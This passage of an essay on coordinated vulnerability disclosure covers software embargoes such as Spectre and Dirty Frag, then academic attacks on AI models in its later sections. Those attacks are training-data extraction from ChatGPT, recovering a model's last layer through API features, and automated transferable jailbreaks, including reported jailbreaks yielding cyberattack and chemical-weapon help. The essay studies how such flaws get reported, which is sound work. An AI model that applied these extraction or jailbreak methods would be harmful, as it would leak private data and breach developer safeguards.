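4. When the embargo ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same function and check that the result matches.

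A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact document by the time the hash appeared in public. It can't prove that the flaw is real or that the document existed earlier. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each entry, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash.

The ledger is most useful for holding Anthropic to its deadlines. Under its rules, the company never removes a hash, even if it later withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the flaws it has reported but not yet published. Anyone who keeps an old copy of the ledger can also check that no hash has disappeared.

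Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted the overdue findings about three weeks after the launch in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten were past the 90-day deadline and still secret, and another 168 were due within a month. The ledger had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since it opened. He also complained that the policy was confusing, because it promised details as soon as a patch came out but said elsewhere that full technical details would wait another 45 days. The 2027 version makes the same two promises with a 30-day wait. They are compatible if Anthropic announces the flaw first and explains how to exploit it later, though the policy could say so more clearly.

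Anthropic has since published many more findings, but Garrity was right to worry about enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for new reports while giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. Project Zero has made ten exceptions in its history. A vendor that hears from Anthropic in 2027 has much less reason to believe that a 30-day deadline will be enforced.

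### Should severe flaws have a shorter deadline?

Project Zero does not adjust its deadlines for severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team reasons that attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one, even though a severe flaw does users more harm. Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days for serious flaws than for minor ones.

Project Zero's statement may well be true, but the expected harm from a flaw depends on how much damage an attacker could do with it, as well as how likely an attacker is to find it. A maintainer with limited time should therefore fix the worst flaws first. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others. Setting deadlines by severity would reduce that problem, at least among flaws reported by the same finder.

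Severity is a reason for faster repair but also for more caution about publication, because publishing a severe flaw before it is fixed does more damage than publishing a minor one. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. The incentive to do so is fairly small, and if attackers are using the flaw, the seven-day target applies whatever the rating.

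The two companies also report different kinds of flaw, and each rule is reasonable for the company that made it. Project Zero says it files only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security, so it would gain little by dividing them further. Anthropic reports thousands, including minor ones, to maintainers who can't fix everything at once.

### Can maintainers keep up?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about one in eight of those reported. These figures are not comparable with Project Zero's record because they include reports that are only days old. They also include 3,225 findings that no outside firm checked before Anthropic sent them to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. If most of the unpatched flaws are real, though,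 maintainers have a very large backlog.

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that shorter deadlines would make maintainers "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported in 2026, except one that took 31. Her claim fits the team's tracker, which lists nine closed reports to the Linux kernel and FreeType, a program for displaying fonts. But nine well-documented reports to two prominent projects are a poor guide to how a small project would cope with fifty, especially since companies pay many of the kernel's developers.

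Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers by having people review most findings, suggesting patches and agreeing a pace with the maintainer before it sends a large batch. These measures are useful, but pacing delays the deadline, which starts only when Anthropic sends the report. As of November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those they reviewed. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. No deadline applies to these flaws, although an attacker can rediscover them as easily as flaws that maintainers are already fixing. Anthropic could publish how long findings wait before it reports them, so that outsiders could judge the whole period of secrecy.

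OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, announced in June 2025, covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software and leaves the timing of disclosure open by default. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, and thought maintainers might need longer to fix them properly. It kept the right to publish when it considered that necessary.

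OpenAI's practice of leaving the timing open is easy on maintainers who are doing their best, and OpenAI, unlike a vendor, has no obvious interest in hiding flaws in other people's software. But open timing worked badly for Google before it adopted deadlines. Without dates, a maintainer with fifty reports also has little help deciding which to fix first. OpenAI could keep most of its flexibility by setting a date with each report and publicly explaining any change.

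## Embargoes shared by many companies: Spectre, Meltdown and Dirty Frag

Project Zero usually negotiates with one vendor at a time, but some flaws affect products from dozens of companies. If one company publishes early, the others' customers are exposed. US senators called Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, to discuss the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told them that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure among many vendors was not.

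### Why a processor flaw got 216 days

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Spectre and Meltdown use those traces to work out passwords, encryption keys and other data in memory that a program has no permission to read. They affected almost every computer made in the previous 20 years. Cloud servers, where different customers' programs share a machine, were at the greatest risk.

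Researchers at Google, several universities and some private companies found the flaws independently. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about them and gave the companies its usual 90 days before publication, Global News reported. That deadline would have fallen around the end of August. After consulting the companies, Project Zero moved publication to 9 January 2018.

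Spectre and Meltdown were unusually hard to fix because nobody can change the circuits in a processor already sold. Chipmakers can update its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, and operating systems can avoid some of the dangerous behaviour. Fixing the flaws generally required both, so the chipmakers had to work with Microsoft, Apple, Google and the developers of Linux. Only new processor designs would completely remove most of the flaws.

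Even with seven months to prepare, the companies released some bad patches. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting. An early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user read protected memory and take full control of the computer. The bad patches support Project Zero's decision to allow more than 90 days. But Manion attributed some of the trouble to a lack of lead time, and companies that first heard of the flaws in January had none.

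### Who knew before January

Intel first told a small group of customers about Spectre and Meltdown, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. The Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could prepare their cloud services in advance, while many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news. The FreeBSD operating system project was told in late December, and OpenBSD, another operating system project, received no advance notice.

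Some of these omissions may have been deliberate. In 2017, OpenBSD had released a fix for KRACK, a Wi-Fi flaw, while other vendors were still under embargo. Manion explained that coordinators sometimes delay telling a vendor whose policy is incompatible with the agreed date, and thought this might have happened with Spectre and Meltdown. Delaying notice may protect the embargo, but it leaves the vendor's users without a patch on the day of publication. It also does not seem to justify leaving out small cloud companies, which ran the kind of shared machine that the flaws endangered most.

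Google left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC learned of the flaws with the public on 3 January. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) reports that Arm's witness replied that her company had done so too.

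### How public code gave the flaws away

Linux developers discuss and review code in public, so they could hide the reason for a change but not the change itself. Operating systems had usually kept their own memory mapped inside every running program and relied on the processor to deny access to it. From November 2017, Linux developers worked publicly on a large change that removed most of that memory from each program's mapping. The change slowed some programs and the developers were adopting it unusually quickly, so outsiders concluded that the processor could not be relied on to deny access.

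On 26 December an AMD engineer submitted a short patch to exempt AMD's processors. His explanation, that these processors did not let programs make speculative references to protected memory, gave readers a rough idea of where to look on Intel's chips. In early January, specialists and journalists began to piece the story together, and the companies published on 3 January, six days before the agreed date. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* attributes the early publication to experts noticing that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws.

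The Linux developers could hardly have avoided making the code public, because millions of computers needed the change and volunteers had to test it. Informing fewer companies might have delayed the ordinary leaks, but it would not have hidden the code. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

### What Congress asked

On 24 January the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had told US-CERT, and what they had learned. It also asked why they had left out hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). The companies answered that they had followed normal industry practice. Intel added that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low.

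At the Senate hearing in July, Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Thune worried that companies with close ties to the Chinese state had learned of the flaws before the US government did. Intel declined to send a witness. It had previously said that the early leak prevented it from telling everyone it had planned to, including the US government. If so, Intel had planned to give the government less than a week's notice of a flaw it had known about for seven months.

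A week would have been too short for the hospitals and power companies that worried Congress, because they cannot safely install a patch without testing it first. In a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, argued that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk. Hospitals and power companies did not need the technical details in June, but a confidential warning in December that a large and possibly disruptive update was coming would have let them book staff and machines for testing.

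A company that warns governments about a flaw before publication has to choose which ones. If it sells worldwide, it can't easily explain why it warned the United States but not Germany or China, and a government could use the flaw for spying as well as defence. Manion suggested sharing with governments that could be trusted to keep the embargo and use the information only defensively. An existing Microsoft programme gave qualified governments five days' notice, but with publication planned for 9 January, that notice would have come on 4 January, the day after the news came out.

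Companies changed their behaviour when researchers found further variants of Spectre. Several told the US government about them more than a month before publication in May 2018.

### A longer embargo that held

Intel later kept a similar flaw secret for even longer. Security researcher Daniel Moghimi reported the flaw, called Downfall, to Intel on 24 August 2022. It was in an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory, and let one program steal data that another had been using on the same processor. Intel disclosed it 349 days later, on 8 August 2023, and nobody had revealed it before then.

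Downfall was much easier to keep secret. It affected only Intel's processors, so other chipmakers had nothing to fix. Intel could block the attack with microcode, which it distributes in encrypted form. The changes to Linux were small and appeared on the day of publication, so developers did not have to debate an unexplained redesign in public for two months.

This shows that a year of secrecy is possible when one company controls most of the repair. The secrecy may not have been worthwhile, since customers kept buying affected processors and sharing cloud servers without knowing the risk.

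### The Linux distributions' private list

Most Linux users get the system from a distribution, such as Debian, Red Hat or Ubuntu, which packages the kernel (the core of the operating system) with other software. When a flaw affects every distribution, each has to prepare its own update. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for two private mailing lists that distributions use for this work. One, linux-distros, has 20 member organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and several small volunteer projects.

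An embargo on the lists can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. The reporter must propose a publication date in the first message. Someone who finds a kernel flaw must first tell the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix, so the 14 days are meant for preparing and testing updates. When the embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail on the public oss-security list for non-members to fix the flaw, but may withhold the attack code for up to 30 more days.

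The lists allow members to share the information only with people on their own distribution's team who need it, not with customers or the rest of their company. Members also may not quietly install the fix for customers before publication, so a large member cannot protect its own cloud business while competitors wait. A member that leaks a flaw must immediately tell the list and investigate.

Membership is open to any actively maintained distribution that meets published conditions, which include having users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of publication. Existing participants discuss each application in public. The companies preparing for Spectre and Meltdown had no comparable public test to meet. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, and one reason it gives is that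 the criteria for inclusion are inconsistent. It has also seen such sharing cause leaks and delay patches.

### Dirty Frag lasts a few hours

In April 2026 Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found a flaw in the Linux kernel that became known as Copy Fail. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says the discovery came from an AI scan that took about an hour. A 732-byte script could give an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine, on nearly every distribution released since 2017. Attackers were using the flaw within days of publication.

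Lee's work led Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws. He found two that together gave the same result, and called them Dirty Frag. One was in code for encrypted network connections and had been exploitable since 2017, and the other was in a less common networking component. Computers with the Copy Fail patch were still vulnerable.

Kim told the kernel security team on 30 April. He then sent the details to linux-distros and set a five-day embargo, well within the list's limit. A third party published an exploit the same day, according to It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root*. The Decoder reports that outsiders had found the same class of flaw independently. This seems plausible, because Copy Fail had shown others where to look. If so, the embargo could have failed without any list member breaking it.

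After the leak, the distributions' maintainers asked Kim to publish his own account, and he did, including working attack code. The University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability "Dirty Flag"* (2026) dates his publication to 7 May. No distribution had a patch ready. Kim gave administrators a command that switched off the vulnerable components, but it could also break some encrypted connections and network file systems.

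The Decoder says that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that Microsoft had seen "limited in-the-wild activity" that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. The second account is probably more reliable, because it quotes Microsoft's post directly and the two attacks have similar effects.

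### Are AI-found flaws already public?

Open-source maintainers had been arguing for more than a week about whether embargoes still worked when Dirty Frag leaked. The argument started on oss-security on 28 April, when Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described a flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

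Stanley's projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) explained that handling so many reports privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with the fixes. If he made reports public on arrival, many more people could help.

Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, thought people should treat flaws found by language models as already publicly known. Willy Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel developer, agreed. He wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because, while maintainers wait, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and posts as Greg KH (2026), said different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge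 a fix.

That is good evidence against 90 days of secrecy for flaws that a standard AI scan finds, but weaker evidence about flaws that take more work. Dahlman (2026), replying to Stanley, distinguished a flaw that somebody finds with a small model on a home computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Some of Stanley's colleagues made the related point that a flaw isn't trivial to find just because it can be found with enough time and money.

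Dahlman also argued that abandoning an embargo does not help get a fix written. In Dahlman's view, models had made flaws much easier to find without making secure code correspondingly easier to write, and treating every report as a public emergency would interrupt maintainers and slow them down further. Another participant, Lucas Holt, wanted anyone who publishes a flaw to have their AI write a possible patch too, so that they don't leave the work to a stranger. Stanley agreed. The request is reasonable, but a maintainer still has to check the patch, and a bad patch can leave them with as much work as if they had received none.

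Tarreau's alternative to an embargo was to release a fix at once, with no revealing details in its description. This protects people who install every update promptly. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected that this approach also hides security fixes from distributions, which cannot study every change to every project and miss some. Demi Marie Obenour, another participant, thought the kernel developers expected everyone to upgrade to the latest release. Obenour (2026) would have preferred the policy of Xen, which makes software for running several operating systems on one machine and warns a list of distributors and cloud companies in advance. She admitted that this would probably require many more people.

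### The kernel changes its rules

On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule treating any security flaw found by AI as public. In *Documentation*, the kernel developers' discussion of the change, Tarreau (2026) replied that this was "only 99.9% true". He had used AI tools to find flaws that nobody else had reported, and he knew that skill and luck affected the results. But he said that the security team had recently received up to three reports of the same flaw within two days, and that most people who thought they had done something exceptional were wrong.

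Two days later, Tarreau proposed that anyone who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public. Under his proposal, they should say that they have a reproducer (code that triggers the flaw) but not publish it, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The kernel's documentation maintainer accepted a revised version on 12 May, and it later became part of the official documentation.

Torvalds defended the new rule partly on practical grounds. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* explains that people on a private list cannot see what others have already reported, so maintainers were spending time on duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes from weeks earlier.

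The rule replaces most of the time limit with a scope limit, since the report comes out immediately and only the attack code stays private. Anand's experiment with the React patches suggests that withholding the code won't protect users for long when the flaw is simple.

Tarreau's draft kept the kernel's advice to report a bug privately when unsure whether it is a security flaw, but it made no exception for AI-found flaws that need a long, coordinated repair. If a model finds a flaw like Meltdown, a public report on the first day would leave nearly every cloud server exposed for months. Others might soon find the same flaw, which would weaken the case for secrecy but wouldn't speed up the repair. A better policy would allow a private report whenever the finder can explain why several organisations must change their products together.

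### How many people to tell

Every organisation inside an embargo can help prepare or test a fix, and every one can leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any given week, independently of the others. With *n* organisations over *w* weeks, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − 0.998^(n × w).

| Organisations | Leak within 2 weeks | Leak within 31 weeks, about as long as Spectre and Meltdown |
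|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 46% |
| 20 | 8% | 71% |
| 100 | 33% | 99.8% |

Doubling the number of organisations has the same effect as doubling the time, so an embargo can safely include many organisations or last a long time, but not both. Manion drew the same conclusion from CERT/CC's cases. CERT/CC usually tells more people than the companies did in 2017, and in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told.

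Manion recommended first telling the companies that make the faulty component, then those that build on it, and occasionally major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. In the example, if 10 organisations know for all 31 weeks and the other 90 find out two weeks before the end, the chance of a leak is about 63%, compared with 99.8% if all 100 know from the start. A leak in the last two weeks would also do less damage, because most of the fixes should be nearly ready.

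Openwall asks reporters to consider what each recipient could reasonably do before the embargo ends. By that standard, small cloud companies should have heard about Spectre and Meltdown several weeks early, and hospitals should have had at least a general warning. Dirty Frag is a reason to keep the last stage of an embargo very short. The distributions' list was fairly small and its embargo lasted only days, but an outsider could still find the same flaw. The distributions could have prepared for that by agreeing, before the details went out, on a temporary workaround to publish within an hour if the flaw became public early.

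## Academic reports of flaws in AI models

In 2023, academics who found flaws in commercial AI models had no equivalent of the mailing list that Linux distributions share for handling flaws, or of CERT/CC, which can bring software vendors together. They therefore contacted each company themselves and borrowed what rules they could from software security. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, both at Google DeepMind, helped write three papers from 2023 and 2024 that reported different kinds of flaw.

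### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, so anyone who can make a model repeat that text may obtain personal details it contains. ChatGPT at first seemed to leak almost nothing, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a kind of request that made it stop responding as an assistant and emit training data 150 times as often as usual. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. In the strongest version of the attack, over 5% of the output was copied text, according to the researchers' post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

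The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August, allowing the 90 days before publication that had become customary for software. Language Log's *Extracting training data from LLMs* dates the paper to 28 November, 90 days after that report. The attack did not work on any other commercial model the team tested, so only OpenAI needed to block it. The team also shared its findings about the other models in the study, such as LLaMA and Falcon, with their makers.

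The team found the flaw 50 days before telling OpenAI. They did not realise at first that the strange output was training data, and they assembled nine terabytes of public text to check it against, which may explain much of the delay. In early August, several other people independently noticed the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly, also without recognising the training data. The trick was therefore already public when the embargo began, and the embargo mainly concealed that the output contained training data. An attacker who read the posts could have worked that out too.

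*Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried to reproduce the attack after publication. Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* reports the researchers' view that OpenAI had blocked one way of exploiting the flaw but had not fixed the flaw itself. The model still contained the memorised text. A later version of the research, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant, up from one in the 2023 paper.

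Publishing on day 90 was still reasonable because Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn developers against using language models in privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards. Developers needed that warning before they trained a model on medical records or private messages, whether or not OpenAI had solved the problem in its own product.

### Part of a production model

AI companies usually keep the internal design of their commercial models secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. The attack also reveals the model's width, which often hints at its total size. The researchers also recovered the width of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering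 its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

The attack relied on two features of the interface that developers use to connect their programs to a model. One reported the probabilities the model assigned to certain words, and the other let developers adjust those probabilities. Together, the two features revealed more than either company had intended.

Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, because a variant of the attack might work on those. They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting the layers, worked with the company to confirm the results, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

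The paper appeared in March 2024. The researchers' disclosure statement gives no date for their first report and no deadline, so readers cannot tell from it how long the companies had or whether they asked for more time. The omission is unfortunate because companies and researchers rarely cooperate this closely on a flaw in a commercial model.

The researchers also had unusual access, since nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. A graduate student with no contacts at either company would probably have found it much harder to get permission.

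Of the three flaws, this was the most like an ordinary software flaw, because the companies could address it by restricting the two features. The abstract gives the widths of ada and babbage, 1,024 and 2,048, but not that of gpt-3.5-turbo. Other researchers lose very little when a figure like that is left out, because they can learn how the attack works and defend against it without knowing one company's secret.

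### A jailbreak that worked on several companies' models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in July 2023, described an automated way to generate jailbreaks. The researchers developed the jailbreaks on small models that anyone can download, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they could not access. The jailbreaks succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

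Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Each company could block the particular jailbreaks in the paper, but the researchers also released their code, which anyone could use to generate more.

The researchers doubted that the flaw could be completely fixed. Researchers had studied similar attacks on image-recognition systems for years, yet developers almost never used the best defences, which were slow, made the systems worse at their ordinary work, and usually stopped only a narrowly defined kind of attack. The researchers suggested looking for alternatives to patching models that could already produce harmful content.

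Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that companies have made their safeguards considerably stronger since 2023, but they report that researchers were still finding universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models in 2026. One of these jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to help with cyberattacks. If Zou's team had agreed to wait for a complete fix, their paper might well still be unpublished.

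The case for releasing the code was weaker than the case for publishing the paper. Other researchers could use the code to test new defences, but attackers could use it to replace each jailbreak that a company blocked. The team could have published the success rates and explained the general method, then released the code later or given it only to people working on defences. Skilled readers could have rebuilt the code from a detailed description, so either restriction would have delayed attackers for only a limited time.

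### What should a deadline wait for?

A software vendor can usually identify the patch that fixed a flaw, but an AI company may have blocked only the examples it received. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that a model has no clear line between exploited and unexploited states. The same request may produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Companies also change their models without telling users which version is running, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce an old result.

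A success rate is more informative than a company's statement that it has fixed the problem. Suppose a jailbreak method works on 80 of 100 test requests. The company blocks all the jailbreaks in the report, but the researcher then uses the same method to generate new ones, which work on 60 of the 100 requests. The company has blocked the reported examples but has done little to stop the method from working.

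If further work reduced the success rate from 60% to 5%, that would be a large improvement, but it might not be enough for the most dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company might detect the repeated attempts and close the account, so the real danger could be much lower. Still, it would be hard to get everyone to agree in advance on a success rate at which the flaw would count as fixed.

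An embargo of a few months is long enough if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that companies can block whole classes of jailbreaks. But if Google is right that the work is long-term, waiting for a complete fix could delay publication for years. Neither view is a good reason to make publication depend on a complete fix. A company close to one could ask for a short extension with a new date, as companies do for software vulnerabilities.

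It would be better to set a publication date at the start and use the test results to decide how much to publish then. If new examples of the attack rarely work, the researcher can publish the method. If they still work well, she can report which models are vulnerable, how often the attack succeeds and its general type, but withhold the prompts and code until a second date. Either way, she would leave out any weapon instructions.

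When a paper withholds its method, outsiders can't fully check its claims, and a company could dismiss them as exaggerated. An independent tester could receive the method in confidence and confirm the success rate.

### Terms of service and account bans

Looking for flaws in a commercial model often breaks the company's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A company can threaten to sue over a breach. It can also close the researcher's account without going to court, which can stop the research before there is anything to publish.

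*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two voluntary promises for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not close researchers' accounts for doing this research.

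Their most important condition for the legal promise was that the company should not decide "at the sole discretion" of its own staff whether someone had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic then reserved that decision for themselves. A promise on those terms, like a company's consent to publication, is least reliable when a finding is embarrassing. The requirement to follow established disclosure practices could cause a similar problem if nobody specifies the practices. A researcher planning to publish after 90 days would want to know beforehand that the company accepted 90 days as responsible.

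A company that offers safe harbour promises not to sue researchers, but this doesn't make it legal for them to hold illegal material. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing evidence of AI-generated child sexual abuse material may be a crime, even for someone who wants to report it.

Companies have since granted only patchy protection. Some promise not to take legal action against people who report conventional security flaws. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that companies often explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, leaving it unclear whether the promises cover people who report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, all exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of CBRN jailbreaks through bounties, but under secrecy terms with no end date. Anthropic also has a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

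Anonymity can partly make up for weak legal protection, because a company can't easily sue someone it can't identify. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form for security flaws, CERT/CC's form and a public database of AI incidents. But an anonymous researcher gets no credit for the discovery, and the company may have trouble asking follow-up questions.

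Some researchers struggle to get a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, using the company's address for reporting problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. A researcher who had found a software flaw could publish it when the deadline passed, but publishing a working CBRN jailbreak to punish a company for not replying could endanger many people unconnected with the company. A researcher could still announce that the model was vulnerable without publishing the jailbreak.

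Companies may have a legal reason not to answer reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help victims prove negligence. If a third party recorded when it delivered each report, a company would gain much less by ignoring one.

### The 2025 proposal: a flaw report, common rules and a coordination centre

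The March 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 authors from AI research, law, security and other fields, set out a broader system. In a post summarising the paper on the day it was announced, co-authors Longpre and Appel wrote that many researchers either did not report the flaws they found or told only one of the affected companies.

The first part of the proposal is a standard flaw report, in which a researcher would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policies it violates. If the flaw concerned a model's answers, the researcher would also say how often the bad answers appeared, as a baseline for testing a fix.

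The second part is a set of common rules. Researchers would get a checklist for good-faith work, and each company would publish its own rules for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them. This is clearly better than letting the company judge a tester's good faith as it likes. Companies would also accept anonymous reports and pay bounties for a broad range of safety flaws, as well as the security flaws they usually cover.

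The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who needs to act. That could include several model developers, the companies that host the models, and the makers of apps that use them. A researcher often can't identify all of these, because an app's maker may not disclose whose model it uses. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the length of the embargo and handle extension requests.

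An independent centre would be well placed to make those decisions because it would have no product to protect or paper to publish. But the summary gives no standard length for an embargo and no limit on extensions. This matters most for flaws that affect several models, which Longpre and Appel recognise are riskier to report before anyone has fixed them. Suppose four companies have blocked a jailbreak and a fifth asks for another three months. Publishing in full would expose the fifth company's users, while waiting would keep the public uninformed about all five companies' models. With no limit on extensions, the slowest company would in practice decide when the embargo ended. The centre could instead publish on the original date and leave out details that would help someone attack the fifth model.

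### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that implements parts of the 2025 proposal. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced it on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without it. The number of fields to fill in ranges from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

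The FLARE-AI form starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the third gets directions to the appropriate authorities and cannot submit the report through the site. Everyone else fills in between six and 30 fields. They can then download the report or choose organisations to receive it. The site suggests recipients based on the models named in the report.

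CERT/CC is one possible recipient and takes the reports through VINCE, its existing system for coordinating software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and assign the flaw an identification number, as they do for ordinary software.

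This review is particularly useful for flaws that transfer between models, because CERT/CC's specialists can look for the same weakness in other companies' products. FLARE-AI can suggest only the developers of the systems that a reporter mentions. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models and lists only OpenAI's system, although Google's was vulnerable too. A reporter who did not know that might never tell Google.

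FLARE-AI leaves the timing to the people involved. Reporters can say whether they plan to publish and roughly when, and they can request an embargo. Coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it among the 12 systems surveyed. In the sample report, the reporter plans to publish in "1-30 days". That range could mean tomorrow or next month, so a company would find an exact date much more useful.

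The FLARE-AI site does not set or enforce a deadline. By default it does not store reports, which protects them if someone breaks into the site but also means that FLARE-AI can't track how long a company has had a report. If CERT/CC takes on the case, it can agree a date with the participants through its usual process. A researcher who sends the report only to AI companies still has to negotiate with each of them, and FLARE-AI does not protect her from a lawsuit or an account ban.

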